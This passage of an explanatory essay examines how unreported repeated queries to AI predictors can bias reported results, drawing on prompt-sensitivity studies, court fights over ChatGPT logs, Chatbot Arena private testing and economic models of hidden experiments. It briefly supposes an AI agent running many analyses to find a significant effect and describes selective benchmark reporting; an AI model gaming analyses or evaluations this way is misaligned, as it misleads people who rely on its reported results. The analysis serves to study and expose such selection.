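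*One prompt is not enough*, by Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), measures a milder kind of selection in tests of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can search, group or compare it. Some accept a short instruction, or prompt, describing the task. A public leaderboard scores each model with a single prompt, which the model's developer may supply. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six models on 11 datasets, with 38 to 45 prompts for each. Language models wrote the prompts, and the researchers checked that they were coherent and relevant.

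With the default prompts, bge-large ranked fifth of the six models. It rose to third when it was given its own best prompts and the other models kept their defaults. When the other models were given their worst prompts, any of the six could reach first place, including bge-small, which had been last. A developer can produce the first change alone, but the second requires one party to choose the prompts for every model, as the author of a comparison in a press release might.

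The owner could do the same to make her dam look safer than a competitor's. Suppose the two dams are identical and the typical answer for each is 10 per cent. If she tries 20 wordings for each dam and reports the lowest answer for her own and the highest for the competitor's, the table gives 4.2 per cent for hers and 22 per cent for the other. Requiring the same wording for both dams would remove most of this advantage.

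Prompt choice usually made a modest difference to the embedding models' scores. The standard deviation across prompts was typically 2 to 6 per cent of the average score, though it reached 30 to 45 per cent for some combinations of model and task. All six models were small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, so larger models' scores may vary less. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also point out that the variation has an honest use, since a developer who tries a few prompts can gain up to 10 percentage points in performance "at essentially no cost". They compare reporting a favourable prompt to p-hacking and, citing Gelman and Loken, note that a developer may do it unintentionally by reporting whichever prompt worked best during development.

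### How much wording moves a probability

Rewording a question can move the probability a model reports even when its choice stays the same, because a probability can shift by any amount. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, a 2026 study, asked a model called Jev to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value, and described the outcomes as either gains or losses. In one version of the scenario, Jev preferred the certain outcome in all 1,000 responses, but describing the outcomes as losses lowered the probability it gave to the gamble by an average of 10.7 percentage points. The drop was 14.2 points when the certain option came first in the list and 7.1 when the gamble did. However, Jev was giving probabilities for which option was the better choice, not forecasting events.

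For questions with right and wrong answers, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) separates the effect of wording from the variation that comes from repeating a question. It tested four models on about 400 questions, each in seven equivalent wordings. With output randomness set as low as possible, repeating the same wording changed whether the answer was correct in 0.2 to 4.9 per cent of cases, while changing the wording did so in up to 16.4 per cent.

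The evidence is less clear for probabilities. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compared a standard prompt with one that told the model it would be scored by its mean squared error. Averaged over four datasets and four model settings, the probabilities from the two prompts differed by 0.12, on a measure that gives extra weight to large gaps. Repeated answers to the standard prompt had a standard deviation of 0.10. With that much variation, two single answers to the same prompt would differ by about √2 × 0.10, or 0.14, on the same measure, so the 0.12 difference is not clear evidence of a wording effect. Llama is an exception, because its answers differed by 0.22 between prompts. On one dataset they differed by 0.25, even though repeated answers varied by only 0.04.

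A person can get different answers to choose from just by repeating the same query. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a forecasting system, which gathers evidence and weighs it factor by factor, five times on each question. With GPT-5.4, the standard deviation of the final probability was 0.041 on average. That is stable enough for most purposes, but the lowest of 20 such runs would on average be nearly 8 percentage points below the mean, so a forecast of 50 per cent would become about 42. The spread assumed for the dam, a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, is about 0.045 in probability near 10 per cent, which is close to what this system produced with no rewording at all. Committing to a random seed as well as the sampling settings would remove this source of choice, provided the computation is exactly repeatable.

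Small additions to a query can also change how coherent the answers are. Andrews and Sarkar inserted notes from the person asking for a forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of the seven notes they tried made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, some by as much as a factor of ten. An expression of optimism and a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent had the largest effects. Additions that look helpful had mixed effects. A summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent, but an instruction to count those returns and start from the frequencies made them less coherent.

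The study's measure of incoherence, the guaranteed betting profit, also equals the smallest correction that would make a set of answers coherent, where a correction's size is the largest change it makes to any one answer. This averaged 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B without any added note, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent of the 15 models. An owner who could exploit contradictions between direct and indirect questions would therefore have little room to change the reported answer with the first model and a great deal with the second. The models varied much less in accuracy than in coherence, so two predictors with similar track records may not be equally hard to steer.

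The choice of documents can also move a forecast, as the missing seepage report did. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, asked language models about 65 prediction markets on whether one side in the war in Ukraine would control a given place by a given date. They gave the models either basic market data or the same data with English-language news, a price chart, a war map and traders' comments. The fuller context raised the predicted chance of Russian capture by 0.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.4 for GPT-5-mini and 2.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the 0.5-point shift could be due to chance. Shifts towards capture were wrong 64 to 72 per cent of the time.

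Khandoga and colleagues also asked the inverse question, whether Russia would fail to capture each place. With a version of Gemini whose training data already covered the outcomes, answers to the two forms contradicted each other in one direction 47 times as often as in the other. A person who knew about such a tendency would need only one query to move the reported answer.

These average shifts are small compared with those in the table. There is also direct evidence that prompts make little difference on average. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested a prompt that guided models through structured reasoning. It changed GPT-5's average Brier score, which measures the squared error of a forecast, by about 0.001, and the change was not significant.

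But an average over many questions can stay the same while individual answers move in both directions, and the owner needs only one answer to move in her favor. If a new wording lowers the estimate for half of all dams by three points and raises it by three points for the rest, a test of average accuracy may show almost no change. An owner who tries both wordings will report the lower answer every time. Similarly, the replication of labelling tasks found that the amount of detail in a prompt explained almost none of the variation in error rates, even though choosing among specific prompts and models could reverse most conclusions.

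None of these experiments measures how much a predictor's probabilities vary across dozens of equivalent wordings of a single forecasting question, and the dam calculation depends on this figure. A standard deviation of 0.5 is within the range of the related measurements, but it is an assumption. A particular predictor could vary much less, and anyone with access to it could measure this for a few dollars.

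### If re-analysing data was always cheap

A sceptic could object that the low price of a query changes nothing, because p-hacking has never been expensive. A researcher with the red-shirt data on her computer could run all 18 analyses in an afternoon, and her only cost would be electricity.

The objection is correct about re-analysis, since a p-hacker, like the owner, can try many times with little effort. In some respects the p-hacker gains more from repetition, because 20 tests give a good chance of a publishable result, while 20 queries shift an answer by a limited amount.

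Collecting new data takes much more work than reanalyzing an existing sample. Twenty analyses of a single sample give fewer than 20 independent chances at a false positive. To get 20 independent chances from the design that Beall and Tracy used, a researcher would need 20 new samples, or 2,480 participants. A misleading result in this kind of science is easier to produce than to expose, because checking it also takes new data. Nosek, Spies and Motyl had to collect a large new sample to discover that their finding about political extremism did not hold up.

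A committed predictor is easy to query repeatedly, which lets the owner search for a favourable answer but also lets the insurer check it. An insurer who suspects the owner can put 20 neutral wordings of its own to the predictor and average the answers in log-odds. Under the assumptions used for the table, that average would fall between about 8 and 12 per cent 19 times out of 20, which is enough to cast doubt on a reported 4.2 per cent. However, the insurer has to think of doing this, and it cannot restore an omitted document it has never seen.

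AI agents are further reducing the work of re-analysis. A researcher used to have to write the code for each alternative analysis and decide what to exclude, and might tire and stop after a dozen. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 as well suited to research loops where the goal is to "measure, try something ...", and says it can coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. An agent given a data file and told to find a significant effect could run far more analyses than a person would. Anthropic also says that the model builds controls and flags results that don't reproduce, which would work against such an instruction. These vendor descriptions don't establish how often analyses run by agents produce false positives.

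Agents do less to make new observations easier to collect, since somebody still has to recruit the volunteers and record what they are wearing. Text labelling falls in between. A researcher can get a new set of labels for a few dollars by changing the prompt, so she can change the data as easily as the analysis. The texts stay the same, however, and the errors in the replication were found only because people had labelled them too. Those human labels were the main protection against false positives. Statistical methods that used a sample of human labels to correct the machine's labels also reduced false positives, but they missed more real differences.

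## Who holds a record of an unreported query

If the dam owner used a predictor on another company's servers, that company received all forty of her queries and may still have them. The insurer sees none of them. The queries cost her very little and involve no volunteers, funders or colleagues, so they may leave no other obvious trace.

### What abandoned studies and analyses leave behind

A scientist who abandons a study leaves records of it with other people. A study like Beall and Tracy's would usually need approval from an ethics committee, which would keep the application. A funder or university department may have paid for it, and the website used to recruit volunteers would have a record of the recruitment. The participants would remember answering questions about their clothes and menstrual cycles. Co-authors and research assistants would know about the project, and at least one computer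 would contain data files. If the researchers had found nothing and moved on, a determined outsider could still discover that the study took place.

Most unpublished studies leave a paper trail, but few outsiders try to follow it, so the file drawer problem persists. Ethics committees generally treat applications as confidential, and funders rarely follow up on a null result.

An abandoned analysis leaves much less of a record. A researcher who runs all 18 analyses of the red-shirt data and reports one may have a script or some saved tables, but these are on her own computer, and she may overwrite them without meaning to conceal anything. If she only glanced at the shirt colours and saw which grouping looked best, she created no record at all. The data file survives, and anyone who has it can run the other 17 analyses, but they can't learn from it which ones she tried.

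A researcher can run and abandon an analysis alone, but a query to a remote predictor has to go through the host, the company that runs the predictor on its servers. The host receives the question and sends back the answer, so it may have a record of both. An unreported query can therefore leave better evidence than an unreported analysis, even though it takes less work.

| What someone abandoned | Usual traces | Who has them |
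|---|---|---|
| A study | Ethics application, funding and recruitment records, data files, memories | Committee, funder, participants, colleagues |
| An analysis of existing data | Perhaps a script or some saved output | The researcher |
| A query to a remote predictor | Question, answer, time and account | The asker, the host and sometimes an employer |
| A query to a downloaded predictor | Whatever the asker saves | The asker, or nobody |

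### The asker, the host and the private machine

The owner starts with the fullest record. A chat service lists her past conversations, and a program that sends queries automatically usually saves the answers. But she can delete that record, or make thirty-nine queries from one account and show the insurer the history of another.

Her employer may have a copy of the query if she uses a company tool. The New York Times gave its staff an internal program called ChatExplorer for querying OpenAI's models. In August 2025, the newspaper told a court that it had preserved about 20,000 new log entries in two months, according to Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's *Opinion & Order Re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs* (2025).

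How long the host keeps a query depends on the product. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) sets out OpenAI's normal rules, which range from indefinite storage to none. OpenAI keeps data longer where the law requires it. The API in the table is the service that a customer's own software uses to send queries.

| Product | What OpenAI normally keeps |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | Each chat until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
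| ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu | Each chat for as long as the customer's administrators choose, then up to 30 days |
| API | Queries and answers in its logs for up to 30 days |
| API with Zero Data Retention | No queries or answers |

An owner who made her forty queries through the API could wait a month before sending her report, and the host would no longer have the text of any of them. Her bill might still suggest that she made more queries than the one she reported, since forty queries at 1,000 input tokens each come to 40,000 tokens instead of 1,000. But the bill wouldn't show what she asked, and if her firm also uses the model to draft letters, the extra tokens could have come from that.

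The host of a stateless predictor such as Scientist AI could still keep a record of every query in a separate database that the predictor never reads.

If the predictor's makers publish its weights, the owner can run it on her own machine. No host then holds a record of her queries, and she can keep or delete any log. If she rents the hardware, the rental company knows how long she used it but would not normally know what she asked.

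If the makers commit to a predictor by publishing its weights, the insurer can check that nobody has altered it and can repeat any query the owner discloses, but the owner can also search in private. If the makers keep the weights on their own servers, they can log every query, but the insurer has to trust them about which version produced the answer.

The claim that unreported queries leave no trace is therefore most accurate for downloaded predictors and often false for hosted ones. This distinction makes little practical difference to the insurer, who can't see the host's records. Several disputes show that such records are hard to obtain, even with lawyers and a court order.

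### New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to build their models. Exhibit J of the complaint contained 100 examples in which GPT-4 produced several paragraphs of Times articles. In a motion to dismiss parts of the case, OpenAI (2024) alleged that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products, that the examples had taken "tens of thousands of attempts", and that the prompts had included portions of the articles.

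The newspaper called the hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false" in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants' Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024). It said it had prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its articles, and had to investigate this way because OpenAI does not disclose its training data.

If OpenAI is right that there were at least 20,000 attempts, no more than one in 200 supplied an example for the exhibit. A single success is still strong evidence that the model memorised the text, however many failures came first, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce several paragraphs of an article by chance. The failures matter much more to OpenAI's argument that ordinary users cannot get Times articles from ChatGPT. They matter for the same reason in the dam owner's case, where the insurer wants to know what the predictor generally outputs about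 her dam.

As the host, OpenAI was well placed to count the attempts. The New York Times complained of OpenAI's "troubling admission" that it was tracking users' efforts to find out whether the company had trained on copyrighted content. But OpenAI also asked the newspaper for its account information, prompts and outputs. A host may have all the queries and still not know which accounts a particular person used.

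In a 2024 letter to the court, OpenAI said that a single independent researcher the Times had retained for the lawsuit had obtained the outputs. It argued that the Times could not keep the prompts confidential after voluntarily sending them to OpenAI's models. The Times replied that it had already agreed to produce much of the material, and that the rest fell under privilege or the work-product rule, which shields material that a party or its lawyers prepare for litigation.

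The court denied a motion of this kind in October 2024 but left OpenAI free to try again. In March 2026, two years after alleging tens of thousands of attempts, OpenAI was still asking for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J and also wanted to question the consultant under oath, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

OpenAI also sought the ChatExplorer logs, saying it was entitled to evidence of "failed efforts at regurgitation" by Times employees. Regurgitation is a model's reproduction of its training text. Wang refused the request in September 2025. She found the logs irrelevant to OpenAI's fair use defence and saw no reason to think that staff using the tool for everyday work had tried to make it reproduce articles. OpenAI also alleged that about five months of the logs were missing. The newspaper called this the "inadvertent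 deletion of a limited set of logs", as MLex reported in *OpenAI 'dramatized' allegations of deleted chat logs, New York Times says* (2025).

The news organisations wanted OpenAI's records of other people's queries. Wang at first declined to make OpenAI preserve all of its output logs, but at the same hearing in January 2025 she raised the possibility that a user might get around the newspaper's paywall through ChatGPT, hear about the lawsuit and ask OpenAI to delete the evidence. She asked, "isn't that directly the problem?", as quoted in a later order from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025).

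In May 2025, Wang changed course and ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). OpenAI objected that this would break its privacy commitments. The order could not preserve queries made under Zero Data Retention, because OpenAI had never stored them.

The preservation duty has mostly ended. Under the court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI could resume normal deletion from 26 September 2025. It still has to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also has to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites that the news organisations identified.

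The news organisations have also obtained some of the logs. OpenAI proposed to search a sample of 20 million conversations and hand over only the relevant ones, but Wang ordered it to hand over all of them with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026, as the ABA Journal reported in *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has complied.

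In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block regurgitation.

In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for what a lawyer quoted in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026) called "hiding and destroying evidence". They accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them (*OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, Law360). By early November both sides were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could settle the fair use question without a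 trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

A sample of 20 million conversations can show how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles, but it is poorly suited to finding one person's unreported queries. OpenAI had spoken of keeping "many, many billions" of conversations. If the sample came from 20 billion, each conversation had a one in 1,000 chance of selection, and for someone who made forty queries in separate conversations, the chance that the sample included any of them was about 4 per cent. Bloomberg Law noted in *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) that the sample left out API customers, so queries made through the API could not appear in it.

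### Tremblay v. OpenAI

The question of failed tests came up more directly in a California lawsuit. Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman, Michael Chabon and other writers accused OpenAI of training its models on their books. Their lawyers asked ChatGPT to summarise the books and attached the summaries to the complaint, arguing that the summaries' accuracy proved the copying.

OpenAI asked for the account information, prompts and outputs from all the tests the lawyers had run before suing. The authors agreed to hand over the records for the attached summaries but not the rest, which the court called negative test results because they presumably didn't support the authors' case. These negative results matter more than the failures behind Exhibit J. A model might summarize a well-known novel fairly well from reviews alone, so knowing how many summaries were poor is useful.

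The lawyers Zolner and Farrior explain how two judges came to opposite conclusions in the summer of 2024. American courts distinguish fact work product from opinion work product, which contains a lawyer's "mental impressions, conclusions, opinions, or legal theories". To obtain fact work product, an opponent must show a substantial need and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. To obtain opinion work product, the opponent must show that the lawyer's thinking is at issue and that the need is compelling.

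Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered disclosure in June. He considered the account settings and negative results closer to fact than to opinion. Even if they were opinion, he said, the authors had given up the protection by relying on the favourable results, because the unfavourable ones were "reasonably related" to them. He rejected the authors' argument that OpenAI could run its own tests, since the company could not recreate the lawyers' tests without their exact prompts and settings.

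In August, District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled him. She held that the prompts were "queries crafted by counsel" and contained the lawyers' impressions of how to question ChatGPT, so the prompts, settings and negative results counted as opinion work product. This made it harder for OpenAI to show that the authors had given up the protection, and it had not done so.

Illman's reasoning about related results resembles the statistical case against p-hacking. Martínez-Olguín was concerned for the lawyers, because a list of their prompts would show an opponent what they suspected and which ideas they gave up on. Both judges had a point, because a prompt is evidence about the model and about the person who wrote it. A bare query count would expose much less of the lawyers' thinking, but OpenAI would also learn less from it about how the tests had failed.

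Later rulings have mostly depended on who wrote the prompts and why. In *Concord v. Anthropic* (May 2025), another court in the same district agreed that lawyers' prompts and the resulting outputs were work product, according to the law blog Inside Class Actions. In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), Judge Jed Rakoff refused to protect documents that a client had produced with an AI tool on his own initiative and later sent to his lawyers. The documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy, and under the tool's terms, what he typed was not confidential.

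In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, also in 2026, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti denied a request for everything about a plaintiff's use of AI in preparing her legal materials. The law firm Baker Donelson discusses the ruling in *A Legal Framework for the Discoverability of AI*. Patti wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons", and that people lose work-product protection only by disclosing material to an adversary or making it likely an adversary will get it. This rule is hard to apply to *Tremblay* and the Times case, where the company that received the prompts was the adversary. OpenAI made that argument about Exhibit J, but in *Tremblay* the prompts stayed protected even though the lawyers had typed them into OpenAI's product.

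### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The same problem arises outside the courts. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a public leaderboard, which companies cite when they release a model. In 2025, researchers reported that a few companies had been able to test several versions of a model privately on the site and withdraw any scores they didn't want to publish. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

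Meta and the site's operators knew about these tests, but readers of the leaderboard saw no sign of them. The unreleased models had to appear in the site's anonymous comparisons to collect votes, which is how the researchers found them. The researchers took part, asked the models who had made them, and used the replies to attribute the unlisted ones. This method can fail because a model can be wrong about its maker.

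The operators disputed parts of the analysis and denied that the practice was unfair. They said they had publicly described pre-release testing since March 2024, and that any company could submit more models. They also thought it made no sense to list scores for models the public couldn't use.

The last point is reasonable, but it doesn't address selection. Suppose 27 equally good versions have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best score will on average be 10 points above that version's true level, by the same arithmetic as for the lowest of n wordings. A company that releases this version hasn't built a better model, though new votes after the release would gradually remove the advantage. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the best is ordinary product development. A reader who doesn't know there were 27 versions can't ask whether the company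 selected for chance or for quality.

Meta was choosing among models, while the dam owner chooses among queries to one model. But you can't tell from a commitment how many candidates the makers tried first. A company could test 27 predictors on questions that matter to it and then commit to the one whose answers it liked best.

### Who can demand the record

In each of these disputes somebody had a record of the unreported tests, but the people asked to rely on the results had no automatic right to see it. OpenAI and the news organisations could at least ask a judge for it. The insurer can't, because it has no lawsuit. It can ask the dam owner for her account history, or refuse to insure the dam without it, but it can't tell whether she has a second account. The host is unlikely to help either. OpenAI resisted handing over even anonymised conversations to opponents with a court order, and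 an insurer would be asking for a named customer's queries.

Suppose the dam fails four years later and the insurer sues and demands the owner's records. If she ran the search herself as part of ordinary business, *Heppner* suggests that a court might well grant the request. If her lawyers ran it in preparation for a dispute, *Tremblay* suggests that the failed queries would have strong protection, so the more carefully she planned the search, the harder it could be to uncover. Both are trial court rulings that other judges need not follow. Under its normal rules, OpenAI would have deleted the API logs 30 days after the queries, almost four years before anyone had a reason to ask for them.

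## What a reader can infer when the number of queries is unknown

Suppose an insurer can't get the dam owner's records and must decide how much to rely on the answer she reports, 4.2 per cent. As before, answers to reasonable wordings have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. If the insurer knew how many randomly chosen wordings she had tried before picking the lowest answer, it could estimate the typical answer.

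| Wordings tried | Typical answer behind a reported 4.2% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 7.2% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 18% |

Without knowing the number of queries, the insurer can't tell which row applies. The owner's effort will also depend on how she expects the insurer to react. Economists study such problems as games between a sender, who gathers evidence and chooses what to show, and a receiver, who knows that the sender may be hiding something. Their models deal with evidence such as drug trials, so we start with an owner who commissions inspections of her dam, then return to queries.

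### One public inspection and some private ones

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) describes a sender who commits to one public experiment and can then run up to t private ones. She chooses each private experiment based on the results so far and discloses whichever outcomes suit her, but she can't forge any. The receiver sees the public experiment and anything she discloses, but doesn't know t or how many results she has hidden. One of the paper's motivating examples is a drug company that has to register some trials but can run others after approval without disclosing them.

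Their main example has a good state and a bad state, and three actions worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. The receiver takes action 0 if the probability of the good state is below 1/3, action 3 if it is above 2/3, and action 2 in between. In the dam's case, the good state is a sound dam, and the insurer can refuse cover (0), offer limited cover (2) or offer full cover (3). At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 the insurer is indifferent between two actions, and it helps to assume the insurer takes the one the owner prefers.

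Suppose the insurer starts with a probability of 1/4 that the dam is sound. A perfectly accurate public inspection would get the owner full cover a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of 0.75. She does better with a lenient inspection that passes every sound dam and two-thirds of unsound ones. Three-quarters of dams would then pass, and a third of those would be sound, which is just high enough for the insurer to offer limited cover. Her average payoff is 0.75 × 2, or 1.5. The insurer knows how lenient the inspection is, so it isn't deceived.

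No single inspection would give her a higher payoff. Dai and colleagues call this maximum the commitment payoff, because she gets it if she can commit to running only that inspection. The calculation follows the theory of Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out in 2011.

### Credible and non-credible beliefs

Now suppose a public inspection has left the insurer believing there is a 1/2 probability that the dam is sound, so it offers limited cover. The owner secretly orders a conclusive inspection. If the dam is sound, she shows the result and gets 3. If it is unsound, she hides the result and still gets 2. Her average payoff rises from 2 to 2.5.

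An insurer that foresees this will treat her silence as evidence that the dam is unsound. Let q be the probability that she was able to order the extra inspection. She stays silent if the dam is unsound, and also if it is sound but she couldn't inspect it again. Given her silence, the probability that the dam is sound is therefore (1 − q)/(2 − q). This is below 1/3 when q is above 1/2, and the insurer then refuses cover. An insurer that holds the belief of 1/2 gives the owner a reason to inspect again, which makes the belief wrong.

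When the insurer's belief is 3/4, it already offers full cover. Nothing the owner could reveal would get her more, so the insurer has no reason to suspect a secret search. A belief of 0 is also stable, because genuine evidence can't restore a possibility that earlier evidence has ruled out.

Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender couldn't gain by revealing any of the states that the belief leaves open. In their example, beliefs strictly between 0 and 2/3 are not credible. A credible belief can still be uncertain, since a quarter of dams are unsound at the credible belief of 3/4. The owner's lenient inspection leaves the insurer with a belief of 1/3, which is not credible.

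### When the insurer knows the limit

If the insurer knows t, the owner can prove that she has hidden nothing. Suppose she can order exactly three private inspections. She runs the lenient public inspection, then uses all three private ones on worthless tests that give the same result whatever the condition of the dam. She shows the insurer all three results, and the insurer can see from the count that she had no inspection left to hide.

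Dai and colleagues prove that a sender with a known t gets the commitment payoff in every equilibrium, however large t is. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies and beliefs in which neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour. An owner known to have 1,000 private inspections can be as convincing as one known to have none, provided she shows all 1,000 results.

Uncertainty about t is what costs her. In their August 2026 revision, Dai and colleagues give a formula for a sender who has either one private experiment or none. For the dam, it gives these payoffs:

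| Chance that the owner has a private inspection | Her best equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 |
| 1/4 | 1.41 |
| 1/2 | 1.31 |
| 2/3 | 1.25 |
| 4/5 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 1.50 |

She does worst when the chance is 2/3, and loses nothing when the insurer is certain either way.

The general proof compares senders who can run different numbers of experiments. A sender with one extra experiment can copy the strategy of a sender without it, then use the extra experiment as a conclusive test and disclose the result only if it is good. If the insurer's belief is 1/3 whenever the dam is sound, this raises the owner's payoff from 2 to 3 for the quarter of dams that are sound, an average gain of 0.25. Across owners with 0 to 13 private inspections, the gains would add up to at least 3.25, but payoffs only range from 0 to 3. The insurer's belief therefore can't stay at 1/3 for all of these owners.

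Dai and colleagues conclude that if the receiver is uncertain enough about t, and the best public experiment leads to a non-credible belief, the sender gets less than the commitment payoff in every equilibrium, by at least some fixed amount. If all the beliefs the experiment leads to are credible and the players' preferences are suitably ordered, the sender can still get the commitment payoff in some equilibrium, however uncertain the receiver is. Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is of this kind. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and gains nothing from more evidence once the judge is just convinced enough to do so.

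If t has no upper limit, there is also an equilibrium in which the receiver, here the insurer, assumes the worst about anything the evidence leaves open. However many results the owner shows, the insurer can suppose that she hid one more. The owner's best response is to choose a conclusive public inspection and accept an average of 0.75. In the January 2026 version, Dai and colleagues show that their main results still hold if each private experiment has a small cost.

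### Other models of hidden experiments

In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, first circulated in 2025, Arieli and Stewart (2026) reach a more favourable result for the sender, even though all her experiments are private. In their example, a buyer thinks a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and will adopt it if the probability of high quality reaches 3/4. The seller repeats one test as many times as she can and, if the product ever passes, shows the buyer a single pass. High-quality products always pass. The buyer doesn't know how many times she ran the test, but knows how likely each number is.

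The seller can still bring the buyer to exactly 3/4, but her test has to be stricter the more runs the buyer expects. Arieli and Stewart's formula gives these figures.

| Average number of runs | Chance that one run passes a low-quality product | Probability of high quality, taking a pass at face value | Probability after allowing for hidden runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 20% | 83% | 75% |
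| 10 | 4.8% | 95.5% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 75% |

The buyer discounts the pass by the right amount, and the seller does as well as she would with full commitment. This result requires that she can always run at least one test. If she might have been unable to run any, her silence would have an innocent explanation, and in this example even a small chance of that would lose her the full payoff.

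Arieli and Stewart's main result uses a weaker definition of equilibrium, which allows the receiver to believe anything after an unexpected disclosure. If an owner unexpectedly produced conclusive proof that her dam was sound, the insurer might then believe it was unsound, and this threat would keep her from looking for proof. Dai and colleagues require the receiver to accept what the evidence proves, which seems more reasonable when nobody can forge it. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, they need a further condition. For a sender who cares only about the receiver's action, this condition amounts to Dai and colleagues' requirement that the beliefs be credible. The product example meets it, because at 3/4 the buyer already does what the seller wants. The two papers therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest.

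The earlier *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models a sender who pays for each hidden experiment and so has a reason to stop. In one example, two states are equally likely and each experiment is right seven times out of eight. If persuading the receiver is worth about four times the cost of an experiment, the sender gives up after one failure, and the probability of the good state given a favourable result is 87.5 per cent. If it is worth six times the cost, she gives up only after two failures, and the probability falls to 80.8 per cent. If it is worth eight times the cost or more, she never gives up, and the receiver can learn nothing from a single favourable result.

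The receiver can respond by demanding a larger number of favourable results. But if experiments are free, no number is enough, because the sender will keep experimenting until she reaches it. Felgenhauer and Schulte apply this to academic journals, where researchers may have to provide more robustness checks to be believed as computing gets cheaper. They note that appendices took up about 6 per cent of the average Econometrica paper in 1985 and about 21 per cent in 2009.

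*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) allows unlimited private experiments but requires a sender who discloses one result to disclose all the earlier ones too. The sender can then hide only the results that came after the last one she disclosed. This rule would severely limit the dam owner, who couldn't show her lowest answer without showing every query before it.

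The rule doesn't remove suspicion about later experiments. In Lou's example, a professor's research has a 1/5 chance of being good. His dean will give him a small raise if her probability that it is good reaches 2/5 and a big one if it reaches 4/5. The raises are worth 1 and 1.2 to him. If experiments were public, he would choose a test that brings her probability to 2/5 half the time. If they were private, she would suspect that he had then looked for proof that his work was good and hidden a failure. He therefore has to use a stricter test that can bring her probability to 4/5. His chance of a raise falls to 25 per cent on Lou's own probabilities, although the paper states 40 per cent, and his average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

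The dean ends up better informed than she would have been with public experiments. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation*, find more generally that private experiments make persuasion less likely and give the receiver better information. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, finds that hidden tests of a product's safety can sometimes leave both sides better off. Knowing t may therefore help the sender more than the receiver. Under the lenient inspection, two-thirds of unsound dams get limited cover, while an insurer that assumes the worst can force the owner to choose a conclusive inspection.

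### From inspections to queries

The economists were not writing about AI predictors, so applying their results here is an inference. Their models assume that the sender can't forge results, which fits a committed predictor very well because an insurer with access can check any reported answer by repeating the query. Scientific studies are harder to check. Felgenhauer (2021) argues in *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* that requiring preregistration can discourage p-hacking but may lead some researchers to fake studies instead.

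The assumption that each experiment brings fresh evidence about the world fits queries to a predictor badly. A second inspection of the dam can find a crack that the first one missed, but a second query about the same documents only gives the value of the same function, Q(y | x), at another point. No wording can prove that the dam is sound, so the owner has no equivalent of the secret conclusive test on which Dai and colleagues' argument depends. If the insurer watches her get 7 per cent and she then searches privately for an answer below 5 per cent without finding one, her silence reflects how the predictor responds to wording, and the insurer learns almost nothing from it about the dam.

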